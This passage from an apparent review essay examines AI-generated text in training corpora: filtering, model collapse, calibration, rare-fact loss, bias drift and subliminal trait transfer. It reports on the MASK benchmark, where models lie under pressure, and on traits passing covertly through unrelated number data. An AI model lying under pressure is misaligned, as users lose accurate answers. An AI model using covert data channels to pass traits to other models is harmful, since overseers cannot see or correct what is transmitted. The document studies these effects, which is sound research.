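The tests so far are tiny. When the team mixed handwritten repetitive templates into human sentences, the score's rank correlation with the true share of templates was 0.93, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. Repetitive templates are easy to spot, so this doesn't show how well the score would work on fluent AI prose. The first way of setting the threshold wrongly flagged 21 percent of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, against a target of 5 percent. Setting it with a separate sample of clean text lowered this to about 4 percent.

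Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. They hid eight invented facts in a small corpus that was 70 percent synthetic and fine-tuned a small model on it. Without removal, the model recalled all eight facts when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when it came from a small chatbot. It did no better after the team removed the most suspicious 60 percent of the corpus. After they removed 75 percent, it recalled six facts with the template text and five with the chatbot text, because by then they were deleting documents that contained the facts.

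The facts appeared so often in training that the model could memorise them however much synthetic text surrounded them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that contamination is harmless, but it does show how filtering can remove rare facts. If a fact appears in only one or two documents, wrongly flagging one of them as AI text may remove the fact from the training data altogether.

These comparisons also need human text of a similar type. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fine-tuning on them made models less accurate about facts, but fine-tuning on the same amount of Reddit text had a comparable effect. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from training on casual online conversation rather than from AI authorship.

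### Whether filtering matters less with more compute

If large models can learn from almost any text, developers may not need to remove AI pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give some support to this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They asked which data produce the best model with unlimited computing power.

The researchers drew 670 million tokens at random from a large Common Crawl pool and made five filtered versions. An English-language filter alone kept 28 percent of the text, a set of simple rules kept 13 percent, and DataComp-LM's full recipe kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text, repeating the data as needed.

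The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text.

This is partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a model trained on them saw the same pages repeatedly, while one trained on the unfiltered pool kept seeing new text. To test whether the result would hold with more data, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with the 13 percent version in samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. They estimate that unfiltered text could become the better choice for the whole 240-trillion-token pool at around 10³⁰ operations. At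 the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on the entire pool almost 700 times, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

The team also deliberately added two kinds of junk: random strings of letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except in the run with the most junk, which had eight times as much junk as original data. That run was still improving when it ended. A scrambled page about Paris still contains "France", so a model can learn something from it.

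Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger models handle junk well because they can distinguish it from ordinary text. A chatbot's confident article with a wrong date is much harder to distinguish from a good page. The theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* covers this case, where the learner can't separate faulty examples from sound ones. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false data could be harmful if it looked identical to high-quality text, but they found no large amounts of such text in Common Crawl.

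But the study's pool contains only pages from before 2023. ChatGPT had been public for about a month by then, so the pool includes almost none of the AI text that developers now worry about. The study gives a good reason not to delete pages merely because they look poor, but it doesn't show whether developers should keep chatbot articles that look good.

### What the progress of leading models shows

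AI text has spread across the web since 2022, and the leading models have kept getting much better. People often take this as evidence that contamination is harmless.

New models easily outperform their predecessors, which is good evidence against the most alarming predictions about AI text in web crawls. If that text did damage as large as the gains from several years of research and investment, new models would have stopped improving.

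This test measures the combined effect of everything that changed between two models, so it can't isolate the effect of AI text. Suppose that more computing power and better training methods lower a model's test loss by 0.20, while AI text in the crawl raises it by 0.02. The developer announces an improvement of 0.18, and nobody outside the company can tell that it could have been 0.20. Outsiders would also see steady progress if AI text had lowered the loss by 0.02. Contamination can help a model, and DeepSeek's developers suspected that it had helped theirs.

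The leading models also haven't been tested with much contamination. A developer who combines web crawls from many years may still have only a few percent AI text, and can reduce its effect further by filtering, licensing books or adding well-made synthetic text. So the models' progress partly reflects how well developers have managed the problem, and is weaker evidence of how models would do on a future corpus in which most pages date from after ChatGPT's release.

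Developers could learn more from their own records than outsiders can from published scores. A laboratory could fit a scaling law to runs on text from before 2023, predict the loss for a run on newer pages, and check whether the actual loss was higher. This would remove the effect of larger models and more data, but it wouldn't separate AI text from other changes in the web.

### The missing experiment

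The most informative experiment would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different versions of one recent crawl. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* shows that such comparisons are practical for synthetic text that researchers add themselves. Comparing the five versions listed in the table would answer most of the questions left open by the tests so far.

| Version of the training data | What it would show |
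|---|---|
| Recent crawl with its AI pages | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| The same crawl without its AI pages | Whether deleting them helps |
| The same crawl with human pages in place of the AI pages | How much worse AI text is than equally many human tokens |
| The same crawl without some randomly chosen human pages | Whether a smaller dataset explains the result |
| A crawl from before 2022, with and without the pages the detector flags | Whether the detector merely removes formulaic writing |

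The replacement pages should match the AI pages in subject and date. Nearly all AI pages were written after 2022, so replacing them with older human text would also make the model's knowledge less current. A drop in its scores might then have nothing to do with authorship.

Imperfect detection is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 24 percent of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 72 percent of those while wrongly flagging 4.5 percent of human-written pages. Deleting the flagged pages would leave a corpus that is still 8.5 percent AI-written, and about a sixth of the deleted pages would be human-written. Comparing the original corpus with the filtered one would therefore probably underestimate the effect of removing all AI text. A more accurate commercial detector would help but would be expensive to run on billions of pages.

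A second set of runs could avoid the need to detect AI text by using pages of known origin. Researchers could take human pages from before 2022 and use a language model to rewrite the bodies of a chosen share of them, as He and colleagues did. They would then know which pages were synthetic and could vary the share from zero to a half. But the rewritten pages would lack the selection and editing that people do before posting a chatbot's answer, so neither set of runs could fully replace the other.

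The amount of computing required doesn't explain why this experiment is missing. Hugging Face used a little over 60,000 hours of processing on high-end H100 chips to train its 192 models, about 310 hours each. The table requires six datasets, because the last row needs two. Training three models of that size on each dataset would take under 6,000 hours. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens would need about 26 times as much computing as each of Hugging Face's models, still little compared with training a leading commercial model. Part of the difficulty may be organisational. Minchev and colleagues describe research on collapse as fragmented, with little shared software and different measures across studies.

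The runs need to cover several sizes of model and dataset, because the effect of deleting AI pages may change with scale. If deletion made small models worse and large ones better, as the regression example suggests it could, a developer training on trillions of tokens could take little reassurance from a result like Hugging Face's.

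## Whether calibration and factual accuracy degrade

Most tests so far have measured average loss or benchmark accuracy. A model could maintain both and still become less reliable, by losing obscure facts or becoming overconfident in its wrong answers. Few studies have tested for this directly, and most of those used far more synthetic training text than a filtered web crawl is likely to contain.

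### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. About 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sort answers into ten groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of the answers:

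ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the following invented example, two models each answer the same 100 questions.

| Confidence | First model: answers | First model: correct | Later model: answers | Later model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80 | 61 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 20 | 11 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | | 72 | | 72 |
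| ECE | | 0.09 | | 0.19 |

The later model gives the same answers but with more confidence. Its calibration error has doubled, and no accuracy benchmark would register the change.

A developer can often fix this with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. Temperature scaling helps little if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so researchers also measure *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

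Test loss penalises overconfidence. A model that gives the true next token a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the loss for that token, compared with 1.2 for a model that gives it 30 percent. But names and dates make up a small part of most text, so a model can become badly overconfident about them without raising its average loss much.

### Why rare facts should go first

Nearly every sentence in a corpus helps a model learn grammar, but a particular fact may appear on only a few pages. In the histogram model of the loop, when each generation's output replaces the previous training data, an item that occurs once has an 84 percent chance of vanishing within ten generations. The chance is 18 percent for an item that starts with ten occurrences and practically zero for one that starts with a hundred.

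A model that can no longer produce the correct date may still write a plausible one, because it still predicts a date at that point in the sentence. The next model cannot detect the error from that sentence alone. Fluency and factual accuracy can therefore decline at very different speeds.

Models already do worse on obscure subjects without recursive training. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports factual accuracy scores for long answers about rivers, disasters and cars. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. A Llama model's score fell from 0.39 on popular rivers to 0.15 on rare ones and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but barely changed on cars.

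A model can give a wrong answer about a fact it still stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least and most viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It finds that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. In recursive training, a later model learns only from what its predecessor writes, so it can't learn a fact that the predecessor stores but never recalls.

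Average benchmark scores can easily miss such losses. If 5 percent of the questions concern rare facts and accuracy on those questions falls from 40 to 20 percent, the overall score drops by only one point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues separated PopQA questions by the popularity of their subjects and found that writing about each extracted fact in turn beat WRAP by nearly 6 points in each of the two least popular groups. The methods scored about the same on subjects with over 10,000 page views a month.

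Even a separate score for a rare category can stay good while the category deteriorates. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. In language models, an average over all skills could hide changes in individual skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a polarisation of skills, in which repeated training on synthetic instructions can strengthen a model's strong skills and weaken its weak ones.

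### Fluent models that forget facts

Keisha and colleagues tested whether models lose facts before they lose fluency. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, and 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each generation, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the training text was continuations written by the previous model, and the rest was human-written. They deliberately kept training light, with half a pass over the data per generation.

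Keisha and colleagues tested each generation on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, using 100 questions from each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The prompts listed four possible answers without letters and asked for a short answer. They divide the decline into three stages.

| Stage | Accuracy | Form of the answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
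| A: knowledge preservation | Close to the original | Follow the instructions | High in the published examples |
| B: knowledge collapse | Falling | Still fluent and correctly formatted | Often above 90%, even for wrong answers |
| C: instruction-following collapse | 28% or less, where guessing gives 25% | Incoherent | Below 10% in the published examples |

With 25 percent synthetic text, the model reached stage B only in the later generations. With 50 percent, it did so around the middle of the run. With synthetic text alone, it reached stage B early and then stage C.

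One example asks about Spanish motives in the Americas. In the 25 percent run, the model gave the correct answer, territorial expansion, with a probability of 0.999 before the loop began and 0.945 in generation 4. By generation 6 it had switched to a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by generation 10. In the run with only synthetic text, the model was producing nonsense by generation 4, with a probability of 0.078.

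Confidence therefore stayed high while factual accuracy declined, and it collapsed only when the answers broke down. Keisha and colleagues measured token probabilities and the share of answers in which every token was the model's first choice. They didn't calculate ECE, so the size of the calibration error is unknown.

The prompt format also affected when accuracy collapsed. On US history with half synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but it stayed above chance until about generation 8 with prompts for short answers. The paper's figures for the size of this difference are inconsistent. The average accuracies reported for the three prompt formats are 72, 58 and 41 percent, but the scale on the graph of the same experiment ends at about 35 percent.

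As a remedy, the team ran the loop on Wikipedia passages chosen for their similarity to the world religions questions. Accuracy on that subject then fell by 0.05 points per generation, compared with 0.84 points on general Wikipedia text. Over 14 generations, those rates would add up to losses of less than one point and about 12 points. This suggests that training on relevant text preserves knowledge of a subject, which isn't surprising, since the team used the test questions to select the text. It doesn't show how to protect every rare subject at once, which a developer of a general model would need to do.

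The experiment also lacks a run with only human text, so some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. The decline was faster at higher synthetic shares, which suggests that model output contributed to it, but the size of its effect is unclear.

### Medical reports without rare findings

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran a replace loop on medical text, where rare content often matters most. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. For each later generation, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again, using only reports written by the previous generation.

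After four synthetic generations, the vocabulary of the reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the team checked. The main conditions left were pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart. In a separate loop on 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

The team also ran the loop with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. Here the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 because irrelevant words entered the notes, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent. Someone who counted only the number of different words would have wrongly concluded that the notes were becoming richer.

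The study's third system, R2GenGPT, writes reports about X-ray images. Each generation saw the real images but learned from the previous generation's reports. The rate of *false reassurance*, in which a report finds nothing acute although the image shows a serious condition, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 percent, so the added danger came from missed conditions.

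Some of the paper's supporting numbers contradict each other. It says the final model detected only 30 percent of real pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), down from 82 percent, yet reported a pneumothorax in 95.2 percent of all images. It also gives 95.2 percent as the share of images the model called normal. These contradictions make the exact rates for individual conditions hard to trust. The collapse in variety is clearer, since only 0.9 percent of the final reports were unique.

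Two physicians also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57 percent of the text from the model trained only on human summaries and about 88 percent from the last two generations.

The team returned to GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports to test remedies. Perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4, and the generated reports initially contained 6,025 different words. The table shows the results after four generations, where the paper reports them.

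| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, constant size | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, up to five times as much | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% human | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% human, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% human | 6.8 | – |
| 75% human | 6.2 | – |

The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual human reports. It doubled the vocabulary but had little effect on perplexity. Adding more synthetic text made perplexity worse.

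When a quarter of the training text was human-written, perplexity returned almost to its starting level, but the model still used fewer different words than one trained only on synthetic text. Perplexity alone would therefore have suggested that adding human text had nearly solved the problem.

He, Xiang and colleagues also describe growing "false confidence", based on the gap between a model's perplexity on its own reports, which fell to 1.08, and its perplexity on real ones. A perplexity of 1.08 means the model could predict almost every word it wrote, as expected when the reports are nearly identical. It does not measure whether the model's confidence in a diagnosis matched how often the diagnosis was right.

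### Direct measurements of calibration error

Very few studies have measured calibration error over generations of a language model, and none appears to have done so in the accumulate setting, where each generation's output is added to the existing training data. The closest is *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, in which the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered 3,000 factual questions and then trained on its own answers. The researchers ran this cycle five times, with three repetitions of each main setting, and tested every generation on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

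The original model was extremely overconfident. It answered 57.3 percent of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was 96.3 percent, which left little room for confidence to rise. The researchers therefore calibrated this model with temperature scaling and applied the same correction to the later ones. The table shows how far the corrected average confidence exceeded accuracy after five rounds. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

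| Training in each round | Accuracy after five rounds | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, two passes | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| Own answers, one pass | 56.9% | −1.7 points |
| Own answers, two passes, ignoring very confident tokens | 56.8% | −1.9 points |
| Half own answers, half reference answers | 56.9% | −19.0 points |

Calibration can deteriorate even when benchmark accuracy barely changes. In the standard loop, accuracy and overall discrimination stayed nearly the same, but the model's confidence increased. Among the fifth of questions on which it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

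Self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3. Each sample of A raises A's score in proportion to 0.3, and each sample of B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. Since A comes up 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the expected changes cancel out:

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The standard loop upset this balance by training twice on each answer and excluding the least probable tokens when the model wrote. This reduced the entropy, or spread, of the model's next-token predictions by 60 percent over four rounds. In a single run without either practice, entropy stayed flat. Web data is subject to similar practices, because chatbots often avoid improbable tokens and developers repeat pages that score well.

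The row for ignoring very confident tokens uses the truncated cross-entropy of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, which kept the model close to calibrated. In a single run, selecting the more confident half of the model's answers left confidence 4.6 points above accuracy, while selecting a random half left the two almost equal. Filtering for confident text may therefore worsen calibration even if it helps against other kinds of collapse.

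Mixing in reference answers, the usual defence against collapse, had the largest effect in the table, but in the opposite direction, making the model underconfident. This was easy to correct. A new temperature, chosen without using any correct answers, lowered ECE from 0.192 to 0.074.

The study was originally meant to test whether calibration degrades before accuracy. One of the three repetitions supported this, and the other two were inconclusive because uncorrected calibration changed too little. Accuracy never fell enough in any run to count as degraded, so the experiment can't show how much earlier calibration would degrade.

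*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) makes a stronger case for an early warning, but mostly uses entropy rather than calibration error. The next table shows the results from recursively training GPT-2 on WikiText-2.

| Generation | Entropy, standard loop | Perplexity, standard loop | Entropy, 10% human text | Perplexity, 10% human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
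| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the standard loop, entropy fell by a quarter while perplexity was still improving. With 10 percent human text, perplexity ended slightly better than it began even though entropy ended more than a third lower, so perplexity did not reflect how the model had narrowed.

A model that learns to predict text better should also become more certain, so lower entropy isn't necessarily a fault. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, the run with flat entropy still ended 7 points underconfident on multiple-choice questions, so entropy is a poor substitute for measuring calibration error.

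Zhang also reports that, on children's stories, the warning came a median of two generations before visible collapse. Part of this lead time comes from unequal thresholds, since the warning required entropy to halve, whereas visible collapse required perplexity to reach five times its best earlier value. Zhang measured calibration error itself only on image classification, where calibration failed later than entropy in many runs.

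The evidence shows that calibration can worsen while accuracy or fluency holds up, but not that calibration generally falls faster than quality. In the one direct test on language models, the change was modest and depended on how the model was trained. In the harshest training loops, calibration and quality eventually failed together.

### Recursion, chat style and post-training

A new model may be overconfident for reasons other than damage from recursive training. It may have learned the assured tone of chatbot answers on the web, which would take only one generation. Its developer may also have made it overconfident during *post-training*, the later stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant.

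Post-training is the best-supported cause of poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, studied six recent models and found that instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, harms calibration. The chat format adds to the problem. The models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26 percent without retraining.

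Huang and colleagues also saw overconfidence grow over several rounds, but mainly by asking models to criticise and revise their answers, which didn't change the models' parameters. Overconfidence can therefore grow within one conversation, without any recursive training.

Further training on human-written answers can also shift calibration. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.247 at its original temperature. Two runs trained on the model's own answers ended at 0.086 and 0.088. Calibration shifted much more in the run trained on reference answers, so a change in calibration between two models is weak evidence that synthetic text caused it.

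The effect of chatbot style is the least studied of the three. Researchers could isolate it by pretraining one model on chatbot prose and another on human prose that states the same facts, then measuring each model's calibration before any post-training. They would need to measure how confidently the answers are worded as well as their token probabilities, because a model could learn to write "definitely" more often without giving its answers higher probabilities.

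A model can train on chatbot-like text without learning to make confident errors. *It's All Training* reports that its SYNTH models, trained only on synthetic text, had the highest factual precision in every size class on subjects from their corpus, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than most competing models. They often declined to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. Their training text was based on sources and included carefully designed refusals, whereas web pages that a chatbot wrote from memory have neither.

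Lost facts are probably a more serious risk for developers than poor calibration. Post-training will change the model's confidence anyway, and adjusting the temperature can correct much of the remaining calibration error. Neither can restore a fact that was missing from the training data. The developer would have to find the original source again and give the model access to it.

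## Whether honesty, bias and other dispositions are passed on

*Degradation* means that a trait wears away over the generations, as rare facts do. A later model that gets a date wrong may have lost the fact in this way. *Inheritance* means that a new model (the student) copies a trait of the model that wrote its training text (the teacher). If a later model treats every nurse as a woman, it has picked up the habit from an earlier model's text and may have strengthened it.

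Researchers can test whether traits are inherited by training two copies of the same student model on text from two teacher models with opposite traits. If the copies diverge, they have inherited something from their teachers. If both change in the same direction, the cause is more likely something the two sets of text share, or the extra training itself.

### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

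A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker's own evidence supports. Suppose a model correctly answers 1932 when asked neutrally what year a bridge opened, but writes 1940 when a user requests publicity for a client who prefers that date. The model is accurate but dishonest. A second model, which has lost the correct date through recursive training, answers 1934 both times. It is honest despite being wrong, yet it would rank below the first model on a factual benchmark.

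*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference by eliciting a model's belief and then pressuring the model to contradict it. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples of six types, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a false claim it has already made. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure.

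Recursive training would complicate a test of whether models lie under pressure, because a later model may know fewer answers and so have fewer chances to lie. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly when asked neutrally, but lies about 240 of those under pressure. The new model answers 600 correctly and lies about 210 of those. It tells fewer lies in total, but its rate of lying is 35 percent, up from 30. A fair comparison would use only questions that both models answer correctly when asked neutrally.

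The confident wrong answers that Keisha and colleagues found reveal nothing about honesty in either direction, because a confident error may be sincere.

### How bias can grow from one generation to the next

Researchers have studied bias more directly, over several generations of models. A bias can be passed on without getting worse. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

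For example, suppose that 60 percent of human-written biographies in some profession use "she". A model that learns this perfectly and samples without restrictions will also write "she" 60 percent of the time, and so will its successors, apart from sampling error. But people often run models at a temperature below 1, which favours probable words. With two options, a temperature of T changes the odds as follows:

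new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

The next table shows the resulting share of "she" at a temperature of 0.8.

| Training text and sampling | Model 1 | Model 5 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic after the first model, unrestricted | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Synthetic after the first model, temperature 0.8 | 62% | 78% | 98% |
| Half human after the first model, temperature 0.8 | 62% | 66% | 66% |

Human text stops the drift in this example, although the share settles above the human level. Human text can't remove a bias it already contains.

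Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied this kind of drift in image models. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels that its predecessor had assigned. The two simplest datasets were pictures of digits whose colour stood in for a social group. Accuracy on these fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and on one of them both measures of unfairness rose by about 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In another set, image generators also trained on their predecessors' output. In the experiment on celebrity faces, grouped by gender, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures.

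Wyllie and colleagues tried two remedies. Using real data for half the training set greatly slowed the drift. The other remedy, reweighting, drew each training batch as evenly as possible from every combination of group and label. This made the classifiers fairer on the digits and the celebrity faces but not on FairFace, a dataset that covers seven racial groups. The first generator had produced too few adequate images of six of those groups, so reweighting had too few examples to draw on.

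The drift was also easy to miss. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, it appeared almost 100 percent accurate and almost perfectly fair. A developer whose test set contains an earlier model's judgments could miss drift for the same reason.

### Political bias in recursive training

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, looked for similar drift in text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model rewrite every article in blocks of 64 tokens, trained the next model only on the rewritten articles, and repeated this for ten generations. A separate classifier labeled each article's political lean.

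GPT-2 leaned right before the loop began. The classifier labelled 46.8 percent of its articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7 percent after fine-tuning on the balanced human set. The share peaked at 67.6 percent in generation 6 and then levelled off. It ended at 41.9 percent when the team kept a random 10 percent of the real articles in every round, and at 42.7 percent when they accumulated all the data. Both shares are closer to the balanced share of one third than the original model's 46.8 percent.

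In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that both methods effectively reduce bias amplification. The later version qualifies this with a second experiment that began with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent even though the team kept 10 percent of the real articles, which they count as a failure to stop the bias. But all the human articles in this run were centrist, so the model was also moving closer to its human data. Training on human text shifts a model towards that text's lean, which helps only if the developer wants that lean.

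Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and falling quality have separate causes, because mostly different neurons correlate with each. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 with changes in quality, and 389 with both. That overlap is close to the roughly 364 neurons that two unrelated sets of those sizes would share by chance, which suggests that the two changes are largely unrelated. However, at the significance level the team used, about 460 neurons would pass each test by chance, so many of the 1,033 may have nothing to do with quality.

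The political labels are also less reliable in later generations. The classifier learned from real news articles, but the model generated text deterministically, which made it repeat itself heavily. By generation 10, much of the text was too incoherent for a political label to mean much.

Models do not always drift rightward as GPT-2 did. In Kovač and colleagues' experiment with senators' tweets, a moderate right-wing lean reversed and a moderate left-wing lean grew.

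### Gender bias with a human-only control

The most informative follow-up is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026). The researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they trained the model on biographies it had written. In "seeded" runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about half of the text was synthetic. In "few-shot" runs, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples.

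To measure bias, the team showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a related one. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences:

gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

After the first round of training, which used human text, the gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42.1 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The table shows the results of later rounds. Some runs kept training one model across rounds, and others restarted each round from the same starting model.

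| Training text | Gap after 4 more rounds | Gap after 5 | MMLU after 4 more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only, same model | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |
| Seeded, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 33.8% |
| Seeded, restarted | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.3% |
| Few-shot, same model | 13.9 | 13.5 | 26.9% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 19.7 | 18.9 | 39.4% |

MMLU scores fell by almost the same amount in the human-only run as with seeded synthetic text, so the loss of general ability came mainly from continued training on a narrow subject. The gap grew only with synthetic text. The paper gives one value per round without error bars, and the values fluctuate, but all 20 gaps from the synthetic runs are larger than any from the human-only run.

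In the seeded run that kept training the same model, the largest changes followed familiar stereotypes. The model had to tell nurses from physicians and attorneys from paralegals. It initially recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and after five rounds this gap had grown to 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from about 20 points to 49. Some other gaps, such as the one for pastors, barely changed, and the one for interior designers shrank.

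The few-shot run that kept the same model shows both inherited bias and degradation. Its gap between men and women rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 as its MMLU score dropped to 24.6 percent, about what guessing would give. The model had become worse at recognising professions in general, which left less room for a gap, so a falling bias score does not always mean that a model has become fairer.

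Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before ordinary quality measures do. That holds for the first synthetic round, when the fairness gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points and MMLU fell by at most 1.6. Their other evidence, that perplexity kept improving, is weak because they measured it on each round's own training text, and synthetic text becomes easier to predict as it becomes less varied. Another of their bias tests, which checks how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence, showed no consistent increase.

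None of the synthetic runs mixed in complete human biographies, so the study doesn't show how much human text would stop the drift. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) proposes three other remedies, including marking text that may be biased and masking sensitive words. Wang and colleagues report that the remedies varied in effectiveness.

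### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Biographies openly contain the bias that the next model learns. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported something much stranger in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which is that a trait can pass through text that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
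2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student fine-tunes on what remains, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared base model might matter.

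Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the shared parameters. The change also slightly alters the teacher's output on number lists, by roughly JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves by

student's change = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

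Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the teacher's change came from a training step that strengthened the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken it.

A model with only two parameters, u and v, illustrates this. Its preference for cats is u + v, its output on number lists is u − 2v, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises both parameters to 1, so its number output becomes −1. The student matches that output with the smallest possible change to its parameters, which gives u = −0.2 and v = 0.4. Its preference for cats is now 0.2, although it trained only on numbers. But if the student is a different model, whose preference for cats is u, the same training lowers that preference to −0.2. The guarantee applies only when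 both models start from the same parameters and use them in the same way.

### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Later experiments suggest that the shared-base condition is less strict than it first looked. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama students trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats, with one run per setting. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

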